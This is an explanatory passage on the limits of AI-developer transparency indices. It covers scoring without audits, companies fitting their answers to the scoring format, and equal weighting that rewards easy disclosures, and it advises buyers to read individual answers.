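All three projects count statements without testing whether they are true. Wan and colleagues gave IBM a point for disclosing the cost of its model, but they did not audit its accounts. If the software firm reported that its refund system made errors in 4% of Polish claims, when the real figure was 24%, a scorer would give it the same credit as an honest competitor. A company can also earn some points without supplying the information. For figures such as energy use, it may answer that it does not have the number and name the cloud provider that does. This rule is sensible because the answer tells readers whom to ask, but a company that scores 95 points may have disclosed fewer than 95 facts about its model.

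A company that discloses nothing publicly may still share information with its customers. The laboratory could give the software firm its test results under a confidentiality agreement and get no credit for it in an index. Similarly, a company that leaves an incident out of its SEC filings may have told the people affected, or a regulator. A low score is therefore a good reason for a buyer to ask the company questions before deciding whether to reject its product.

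Companies can also tailor their answers to the scoring. Almost all of IBM's answers in 2025 follow the format of the examples the index team supplied. This is acceptable if the answers are accurate, and a common format makes companies easier to compare. Companies that wrote their own reports were somewhat more open than the rest, so skilful form-filling does not fully explain their high scores. On six indicators that depend on something anyone can look up, such as a change log or downloadable weights, they averaged 4.6 points and the rest averaged 3.5.

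The greater danger is that every indicator counts equally. A company earns one point for publishing an organisation chart and one for its risk tests, although the chart is easier to produce and less likely to embarrass anyone. A company seeking a higher rank could collect the easy points first, raising its total without telling the retailer anything it needed to know.

The retailer can avoid this problem by ignoring the total and reading the few answers that affect it, such as how the developer announces new versions, what languages the training data contain and which risks the developer tested. Some blanks are also informative. On 27 indicators, Anthropic answered that the information was proprietary, which suggests that it exists and that a customer could ask for it.
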